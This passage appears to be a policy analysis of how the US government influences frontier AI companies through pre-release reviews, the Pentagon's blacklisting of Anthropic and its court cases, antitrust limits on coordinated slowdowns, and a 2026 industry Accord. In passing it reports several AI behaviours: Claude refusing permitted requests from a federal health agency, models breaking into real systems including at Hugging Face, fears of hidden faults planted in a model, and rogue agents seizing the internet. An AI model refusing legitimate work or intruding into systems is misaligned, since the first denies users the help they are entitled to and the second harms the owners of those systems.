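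The limit on staff access could burden developers more than any other part of the framework. A company that uses its newest model to write code and run experiments for the next one would lose some of that help for up to 30 days. The limit would also give the government some influence over internal use, which the June order barely mentions. Both effects depend on how strictly officials apply the limit, and companies have a reason to negotiate exceptions.

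The framework appears not to cover open-weight models. Their developers therefore avoid a review, but some fear that customers will prefer models that seem to have the government's approval. The Chinese open-weight models that worry Washington most also fall outside the framework, although the government can still test them, as it did with Kimi K3.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework, arguing that the largest companies benefit when only they know the rules. It was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Companies that wanted to become trusted partners also did not know who qualified, as The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported. There are good reasons to hide the details of a hacking benchmark, but it is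 much harder to see why the procedure for submitting a model or joining the list of partners should be secret.

### Does a voluntary system stay voluntary?

Critics already doubt that the arrangement is voluntary. Nolan quotes Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who calls it a "de facto licensing regime". The law firm Ropes & Gray makes the milder prediction that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to become an expected standard, and that companies outside them may face informal pressure.

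Much of the cooperation came before the June directive, so the directive cannot explain all of it. By early May, all five major developers had testing agreements with CAISI, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments. The benefits of these tests to developers include expertise in classified subjects and some protection from blame if a model later causes harm.

Officials have asked for more since June. In September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the UK AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official who called this "our policy with every new frontier model". The British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the policy may be newer or less consistent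 than the official suggested.

Anthropic's conduct is on the record and fits the report. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes a letter in which the British institute's director says that Anthropic gave no organisation outside the United States access to Mythos 5.1. A Greek article, enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, quotes Anthropic's announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. Google has also said that it will release Gemini 4 Argon only after finishing tests with American agencies and a small group of partners, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet*. Google may have wanted to be careful anyway, after a summer in which other companies' models broke into real systems.

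A simple calculation helps to show when a company would volunteer out of fear alone. Reviews delay a launch, but they may make a later directive less likely. Suppose that each day of a forced withdrawal costs twice as much as a day of delay, because customers already depend on the model. Ignoring any other benefits, volunteering pays if:

Fall in the chance of a directive > days of delay / (2 × days of withdrawal)

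| Delay from the review | Expected length of a withdrawal | Necessary fall in the chance of a directive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 18 days | 28 percentage points |
| 30 days | 18 days | 83 percentage points |
| 30 days | 180 days | 8 percentage points |

Few companies would accept a full 30-day delay to avoid a directive if they expected every directive to last 18 days, as the one in June did. But on 12 June Anthropic did not know how long the ban would last. A company that fears losing its best model for half a year will accept a long review even if the review makes a directive only slightly less likely. Unpredictability therefore gives officials leverage, and they would lose some of that leverage by publishing clear rules about when they would intervene.

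Volunteering for review may not much lower a developer's risk of later restrictions. Anthropic worked with the government on Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch and received a directive three days after it. No public part of the framework exempts reviewed models from later export controls. Developers therefore have less to gain from cooperating, but they still have to worry that refusing would attract attention.

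A company can decline a review without breaking any law, but doing so has probably become quite risky since June for a large developer with foreign customers. A small American company that sells mainly at home has less to fear from an export directive, though it may want federal contracts or a place among the trusted partners. Congress could replace this system with an open one. Nolan reports that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would give oversight to a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned", as co-sponsor Lori Trahan put it.

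Developers can also make themselves less vulnerable. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an alert from another law firm, advises them to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A company that could do this reliably would lose only its foreign users if it received a similar directive. But the checks would be intrusive, and they would make it easier for officials to restrict foreigners, because doing so would no longer cut off American businesses and voters.

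The government has least control over models whose weights are public. The Commerce Department's export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can download, and the government can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Officials would have to act before publication, and the company could argue that this violated its freedom of speech. A developer could publish its weights to avoid both the review and the risk of a recall, but it would be giving away the model it had hoped to sell.

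## What happens when a company refuses the government's terms as a customer?

A government can also influence an AI company as a customer, by setting purchase conditions that it could not impose by law. The company can normally refuse them and sell to somebody else. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's conditions in February 2026, the Pentagon tried to stop military contractors from dealing with the company at all. Anthropic challenged this in two federal courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

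### How buying becomes influence

A government's simplest method is to write a condition into the contract. President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI" directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. A supplier that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem has to pay to remove its model. The First Amendment would probably stop Congress from dictating what every chatbot says about race or gender, but the government has much more freedom to specify what it wants as a buyer. Developers would rather not train a separate frontier model for one customer, so a condition like this could change the model that everyone uses. The pressure looks modest here because a company can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing the instructions it gives its model.

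Classified work also requires a security clearance. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret clearance for its facilities after 18 months of vetting. Officials can threaten to revoke a clearance, but the long wait protects companies that have one, since a rival without one can't replace them quickly.

An agency that no longer wants a supplier can stop buying from it. Shutting the supplier out of future contracts is harder, because the ordinary procedure gives the company notice and a chance to respond. A supply chain risk designation skips most of that procedure. Congress created the Pentagon's version of this power in 2010 because it feared that hostile suppliers would slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military computers. It made little sense to give advance notice to a supplier that might be working for a foreign spy agency.

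The effects can spread far through contractors. The Pentagon buys much of its technology from large companies that build other firms' products into their own, and a ban on one product binds these contractors and their subcontractors. A nervous contractor may go further than the ban requires, because changing its AI model usually costs much less than losing its military business.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

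*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

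In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this a general policy on 9 January 2026, instructing officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering. The emails were courteous, though both sides were also airing their views in public.

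Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

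Hegseth never carried out this threat, which would have stretched the Act from setting which orders a company fills first to setting the terms of sale. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms. Anthropic could have argued that the two restrictions were among its regular terms, or that a Claude without them was a product it had never supplied. A court might still have sided with the government in a military emergency, so Anthropic had reason to take the threat seriously.

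Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon what it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both sell to the military, so on a literal reading Anthropic would have lost the cloud companies that supply much of its computing power.

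The formal determination came on 3 March, under two laws. It was narrower than Hegseth's post, excluding Anthropic only from certain military contracts and subcontracts. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### What each side was afraid of

An army needs to know that its tools will work during an operation. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude, or change its behaviour, if the company thought soldiers had broken one of its limits. He later told the court that at a meeting in December Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. A missile attack could be over before the company responded. People can also disagree about when an automated defence becomes an autonomous weapon, and a commander can't leave that decision to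 a supplier's lawyers.

The Pentagon also argues that an unelected company like Anthropic is not entitled to decide how the military uses its products. Congress and the courts set limits on what the military may do, and elected leaders answer to voters for what it does within those limits. If every supplier added its own restrictions, a commander using five products would have to follow five sets of private rules. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business. He objects to a supplier selling the military an essential product while reserving control over how the military lawfully uses it.

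Anthropic replied that it knew its product's limits and did not think Claude could reliably run lethal autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, Amodei argued that the law had not caught up with AI. Officials can lawfully obtain a great deal of personal information, and people have kept some privacy partly because no agency had the staff to read it all. A model can read it all, so a promise to obey the law offers less protection than it used to. Anthropic also said that it had never objected to a particular military operation. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the Pentagon was in little danger of being forced to accept Anthropic's terms.

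The evidence about how Claude works also favours Anthropic. Once the Pentagon has installed Claude Gov, the special version the military uses, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what soldiers ask it. The two restrictions were promises in a contract, which the company had no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers must test a new version before it can replace the old one. The government eventually stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation, and argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version by building in a hidden fault. Testers could miss such a fault in any developer's model, not just Anthropic's.

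The military's fear better fits a more ordinary risk, which is that a model will refuse a request because of its training. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and that training remains whatever the contract permits. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem, but a soldier under fire couldn't wait for that. Signing the Pentagon's clause would not have removed this risk. Anthropic's rivals also train their models to refuse requests, so the risk seems a better reason to test every model carefully and keep a second supplier than to exclude Anthropic alone.

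### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic had to sue twice because challenges under one of the two laws, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. It brought its other claims before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco.

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Anthropic won | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |
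| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | A person |
| Last item in the list of dangers | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Is malicious intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it was a contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic get a fair procedure? | No | Yes |

Both laws list sabotage and "maliciously" introducing unwanted functions first. Judge Lin read § 3252 as a law against covert attacks. She could not see how it applied to a company that openly insisted on contract terms, and she did not think being stubborn or asking awkward questions made a supplier an adversary.

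myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, said they had "no quarrel" with her conclusions. But they held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant under FASCSA and only its actions mattered. Anthropic admitted that it trained Claude not to perform some tasks. The judges accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but still found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that Anthropic would manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing military work.

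Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought FASCSA also required malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). She wrote that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law was meant to address, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Republican presidents appointed all three judges, so the split did not follow party lines.

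FASCSA's wording gives some support to both readings. Lawyers often interpret a general word at the end of a list in light of the specific ones before it. Here the other items are sabotage, malicious functions and extracting data, so "manipulate" probably means something underhand too. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, which suggests that it did not mean the word to cover the rest. The majority's reading could cover ordinary business decisions, because every software company decides what its product will and won't do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), another law firm's analysis, asks whether a cloud company would be a supply chain risk if it said it would cut off service over an unpaid bill.

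### How much the judges trusted the Pentagon

The two courts also differed in how closely they examined the Pentagon's reasons. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. It had taken the same approach on 8 April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war.

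Judge Lin agreed that she owed the government deference, but she looked for a concrete reason to expect sabotage and found none. The Pentagon had praised Claude for two years and had recorded no concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk until the week of the ultimatum. Michael, who was negotiating the contract, also wrote the risk assessment, though the Pentagon's rules required it to come from its intelligence chief. Hegseth told Congress that no milder measure would work but did not say which ones he had considered.

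The D.C. Circuit relied partly on Claude's refusals at the public health agency and partly on an Anthropic executive's remark about a military operation. Both are weak evidence that Anthropic would disrupt the military. The executive had questioned the use of Claude while talking to another supplier, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The refusals better support the majority's other worry, that "overly constrained" models could stop unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail (quoted in Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

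Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's public criticism, but they disagreed about whether the criticism had caused the designation. The timing doesn't settle this, because Amodei announced his refusal and criticised the Pentagon's demand in the same statement. The officials' statements are more revealing. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael wrote that the risk had increased partly because the company had become hostile in the press. An official worried only about reliability would have had little reason to mention the press. Judge Lin also gave weight to Hegseth's order that contractors cut all ties with Anthropic, which the government admitted had no basis in law. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the narrower exclusion, which is much easier to explain as the result of a failed negotiation.

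Lastly, the courts disagreed about procedure. Anthropic saw the documents behind the designation only after it sued. Judge Lin held that the company should have had a chance to respond before the designation, since the matter was not too urgent to wait. The D.C. Circuit found that prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough, and pointed out that war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute. Anthropic did respond, and on 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision. A later response was unlikely to change the decision, because Hegseth had already publicly called it final.

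### Where the case stands

Neither ruling requires the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. Judge Lin struck down the § 3252 designation and blocked the president's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She also refused the government's request to delay her injunction by a week. The government had appealed her preliminary injunction in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

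The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon exclude Anthropic from its contracts and stop contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Other agencies can still use Claude. This penalty is much smaller than the one the president and Hegseth announced in February, but it is still serious for a company that wants military customers.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026). Appeals courts rarely grant such requests. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers this one more promising than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. But the majority took care to avoid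 an open conflict by resting its decision on the different wording of FASCSA, which gives the other judges less reason to intervene.

### What the other developers agreed to

The Pentagon had found a willing supplier before it blacklisted Anthropic. Earlier that week, the press reported that xAI had agreed to let the military use its Grok models on classified systems for all lawful purposes.

OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of Hegseth's post. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes", but said the military would not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, and its staff with security clearances would stay involved. After criticism from its users and others, it added wording that ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed the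 safeguards as "safety theater".

OpenAI's written limits look much like the two that the Pentagon had refused to accept from Anthropic. The main difference is who decides what they mean. OpenAI's limits rest largely on existing law and Pentagon policy, which government lawyers interpret, whereas Anthropic wanted to prohibit some uses even if they were lawful. According to press reports in April, Google had a similar contract, which discouraged mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without proper human oversight but gave Google no right to veto a lawful operation.

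OpenAI does keep some practical control because it runs its model in the cloud, where it can observe and block requests in a way that Anthropic couldn't with Claude Gov. It is odd that the Pentagon accepted this arrangement so quickly if its main fear was a tool that might refuse during an operation. Officials may have cared more about the principle that no supplier should have a veto, and they may also have trusted OpenAI more.

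xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms before the blacklisting, and OpenAI must have been negotiating before Hegseth's post, so the blacklisting does not seem to explain why they were willing to agree. Their willingness gave the Pentagon a better alternative to a deal with Anthropic. Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers, and in March they filed, in a personal capacity, a brief supporting Anthropic.

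### What it cost

The original contract was worth very little to Anthropic. It would have paid at most $200 million, and in the first nine months of 2026 the company took in that much in less than two days. The danger was that other customers would leave. More than a hundred businesses asked Anthropic about the government's actions, and many worried about the consequences of being associated with the company. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with the military.

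Anthropic told Judge Lin that if the measures stood in full, it would lose 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other military-related customers, and several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The company had an incentive to make this forecast high. It later claimed, according to Military Times, that the designation had already cost it billions. The loss is hard to check because it depends on how many customers would have signed up otherwise. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would equal 9% of the company's revenue in the first nine months of the year.

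Anthropic has grown rapidly since then, but that doesn't prove that blacklisting is harmless. On 26 March, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction blocking the president's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, less than four weeks after they were announced. The narrower FASCSA exclusion was never suspended. Anthropic has shown that it can thrive while shut out of military contracts, but not that it could survive if every company with military business had to stop dealing with it.

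The situation may have been more confusing for contractors. Trade associations told the court that their members had had contracts terminated and partnerships frozen, and that some needed to rebuild products containing work Claude had helped produce. Under the clauses that implement FASCSA, a contractor may have to identify where it uses Anthropic's products in government work, report this and stop if the Pentagon tells it to. The contract determines whether its payroll or marketing department may keep using Claude.

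Steptoe reported in October that the Pentagon still hadn't posted a formal exclusion order in the government's public contracting database, a step it must take to enforce the exclusion broadly. The Pentagon had nevertheless told some contractors to remove Anthropic's products, and suggested that using them on certain systems was forbidden even for work unrelated to a government contract. Steptoe thinks this may go beyond the law. A contractor could refuse and wait for a formal order, but few are likely to risk their standing with the Pentagon over a choice of software.

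The dispute also hurt the military. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove a product that Hegseth had praised in February, so the soldiers whose safety he had invoked had to switch to something else. Other parts of the government were still asking Anthropic for help at the time, and they kept access to its best technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model at about the same time.

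## Can a government make rival AI companies act together?

The Pentagon could do without Anthropic because other developers were willing to take its place. The same competition makes it hard for any AI company to be cautious. A developer that delays a model for more safety tests may lose customers to competitors that don't, so every company may keep going even if they would all prefer to slow down together.

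### Why nobody wants to slow down first

Suppose two companies each decide whether to slow down or continue. Each number is the value one company places on an outcome, counting both profit and danger. Its rival would assign the same numbers from its own position.

| | Rival slows down | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company continues | 4 | 1 |

Each company is one point better off if it continues, whatever its rival does. Both therefore continue and get one point each, although they would have got three each if both had slowed down. A government could change this result by imposing a penalty of more than one point for continuing.

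Anthropic has suggested that its own preferences are different. In an essay in June 2026, it said it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*. This implies that racing ahead while everyone else waited would be worth less than 3 to Anthropic. If it were worth 2, and q is the chance that the rival slows down, the company should slow down when:

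3q > 2q + (1 − q), or q > 1/2

In that case the government would only have to make each company confident that the others would slow down, for example through inspections, and wouldn't have to punish anyone. This becomes harder as the number of companies grows. If a company has four rivals, and slowing down helps only if all four do so, each rival has to be about 84% likely to slow down for there to be a 50% chance that they all will (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5, if they decide independently). Anthropic also gave up little by making its offer, because nobody can yet verify a pause.

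Public appeals have not created this confidence. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a letter asking all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused.

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

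Dario Amodei made his own appeal in an essay on 12 September because he feared that large groups of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet within six months. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in the companies, coordinating the industry's pace and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match it. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with Amodei that day. Embedded evaluators could give rivals some of the confidence they lack, but only if the evaluators are free to report their findings outside the company.

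### When cooperation breaks the law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. Felstead warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as one of these. Arguing that the pause was for safety might not help, since the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling it an attack on the Act's basic policy. A company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage it caused.

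The legal risk depends on the design of the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities and other developers pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little risk. If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the arrangement is riskier but defensible. A formal agreement among the companies is the riskiest. The commitments and inspections that would make a pause effective would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had agreed to it.

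Six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The case looks weak if it rests on executives publicly agreeing with an essay, since that does not commit them to any particular delay. But Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. The suit therefore gives the companies another reason to seek help from the state.

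Antitrust worries also discourage cooperation that would not slow any company down. Chinese developers have trained models on answers extracted from American models, a technique called distillation. American companies could spot this more easily if they compared suspicious accounts. But the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

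The law is probably only part of what keeps the companies from acting together, because they are fierce competitors and some of their leaders are personal rivals. They can cooperate when they want to. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic jointly evaluated models they had already released, though Lawfare suggests that fear of regulators may have kept unreleased models out of the evaluation.

### What a government can add

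A government can bring the companies together so that each hears what the others are prepared to do. It can also set a common standard that auditors can check the companies against. Neither step protects the companies from an antitrust suit.

Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, could issue guidance on what they would tolerate. They withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024 and have not replaced them. But federal guidance would not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing, so a reliable waiver needs a basis in statute.

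In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that antitrust law should not prevent companies from sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress passed a law protecting such sharing 20 months later. A bipartisan bill introduced on 23 July 2026 would give similar protection to AI companies that share information or coordinate delays to deal with specified dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a serious loss of human control. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those dangers, and it would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay. Just Security's article was written by supporters of the bill who had helped develop the idea.

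A binding order would solve more of the problem. If a law required every developer to stop at a certain level of capability, companies would not be conspiring by obeying it, and none would lose business to a rival that could lawfully continue. Felstead considers this the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The Commerce Department showed in June that it could restrict one company's models within hours, but a limit on what all American developers may build would probably need an act of Congress.

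### Agreements under the Defense Production Act

The president already has one way to protect cooperation between competitors. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act covers "voluntary agreements" that companies make with the government's approval. Unlike most of the Act, it has no expiry date. Officials must first publish rules for making such agreements, and then:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparations for it. A Senate-confirmed official can take over from there, after consulting the FTC and getting the attorney general's approval.
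2. The official chairs meetings with the companies, which the attorney general and the FTC's chairman or their delegates attend. The public can usually attend too, unless the subject is secret or otherwise exempt, and somebody keeps a full transcript.
3. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress.
4. The attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would reasonably achieve the purpose, and publishes that finding in the Federal Register.
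5. The agreement takes effect for five years, and officials can renew it. They can also change or end it at any time.

A company that took part would have a defence against antitrust suits, but not complete immunity. It would have to prove that it had followed the agreement and that officials had actively supervised it. Congress replaced the original blanket immunity with this narrower defence in 1975, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020). The defence probably doesn't cover state consumer protection laws, so subscribers might still be able to sue under those laws.

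Governments have mostly used the section to increase production. Within a year of the Act's passage in 1950, officials had approved 30 agreements, including ones with makers of tanks and artillery shells, according to White & Case (2020), a law firm. More recently, the Justice Department approved a consortium to secure the supply of nuclear fuel. In June 2026, President Trump invoked the section to help arms manufacturers fix munitions shortages during the war with Iran. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential ‘collusion’ through Defense Production Act* (2026) quotes a Pentagon official as saying the companies could "essentially collude".

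An agreement to share information about distillation, jailbreaks or stolen weights would easily qualify under this section. An agreement to slow down is a harder case. The section does not expressly require an agreement to increase output, so a president who believed that the AI race endangered national defence could try to use it for a slowdown. But the attorney general would have to find that no less restrictive measure would work, and the courts have no obvious precedent for an agreement to produce less of something for the sake of defence.

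The process is also slow by the standards of the AI industry. During the pandemic, officials took nearly eight weeks to publish a draft agreement on medical supplies after the president authorised one. The Pentagon official in charge of the munitions effort had been working on it since about the previous September, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. An agreement on AI would therefore not be of much use in an emergency unless it was already in place.

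Using section 708 would give the president a good deal of power over the industry. Only the president can initiate an agreement, whereas the July bill would let the companies do so. Participants must let officials inspect their records of the agreement, and if officials ended it, the companies would lose protection for anything they did afterwards. But section 708 doesn't oblige any company to join, and one that thought it could win the race might stay out.

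### From the 2023 commitments to the Accord

Both Biden and Trump have preferred to collect promises from AI companies. In July 2023 the Biden White House announced commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed a year later. The Accord that President Trump signed in September 2026 has fewer signatories. Amazon and Microsoft, which signed in 2023, did not sign it, but Musk's AI company signed for the first time.

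| | 2023 commitments | 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | Six companies and the president |
| Promises | Eight, including safety testing, sharing information about dangers, protecting model weights and marking AI-generated content | Four layers of controls and audits, and regular meetings on standards |
| Verification | Public reporting by the companies, with no monitoring | An outside auditor for each company |
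| Penalties | None | None |

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored how well the 16 companies had kept their promises. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

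These scores measure what the companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the eleven companies also had few valuable model weights to protect. The study also can't show whether the promises changed anyone's behaviour, because a company might have done the same things anyway. But a promise that outsiders can't check does little for coordination, since rivals can't check it either. The promises also looked fragile when the presidency changed hands after the 2024 election, as only some signatories told reporters that they would keep them, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

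The Accord is more specific about how a company should check itself. Each signatory promises to:

- monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and chemical threats, and stop them from breaking into other systems, as OpenAI's had done at Hugging Face
- give an internal team responsibility for making sure that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls
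- have an independent committee of its board oversee the work, receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The auditors are an improvement on 2023, but their task is narrow. They are to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), so a company with undemanding controls could pass. Business Standard notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits that have little in common. None of the four layers explicitly covers the theft of model weights, the area where the 2023 signatories had done worst.

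The dates agreed on 3 December apply to all four layers. By 31 December, each company is to hire its auditor, form an internal team and announce a process for keeping its models out of systems they should not enter. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance (CNA, 2026). Auditors may therefore start work a month before there is a common minimum standard to audit against.

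The law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns. The president's signature does not remove those concerns. Nothing public indicates that the administration followed the section 708 procedure, so the companies probably cannot use the defence that section provides.

The Accord does not limit the pace of development, and no company's promise depends on what the others do. Trump called it "morally binding", according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Accord could still help the companies coordinate if they adopt a demanding minimum standard and the auditors publish enough for rivals to see who is meeting it. Each company would then have less reason to fear that spending on safety was putting it behind.

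### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after signing the Accord, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, after his preferred name for AI. Its leader is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton, a former corporate lawyer, chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, during Trump's first term. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

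The Force must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by early February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. Under its charter, which the White House has not published, the Force will reportedly consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the report will also cover standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation could do.

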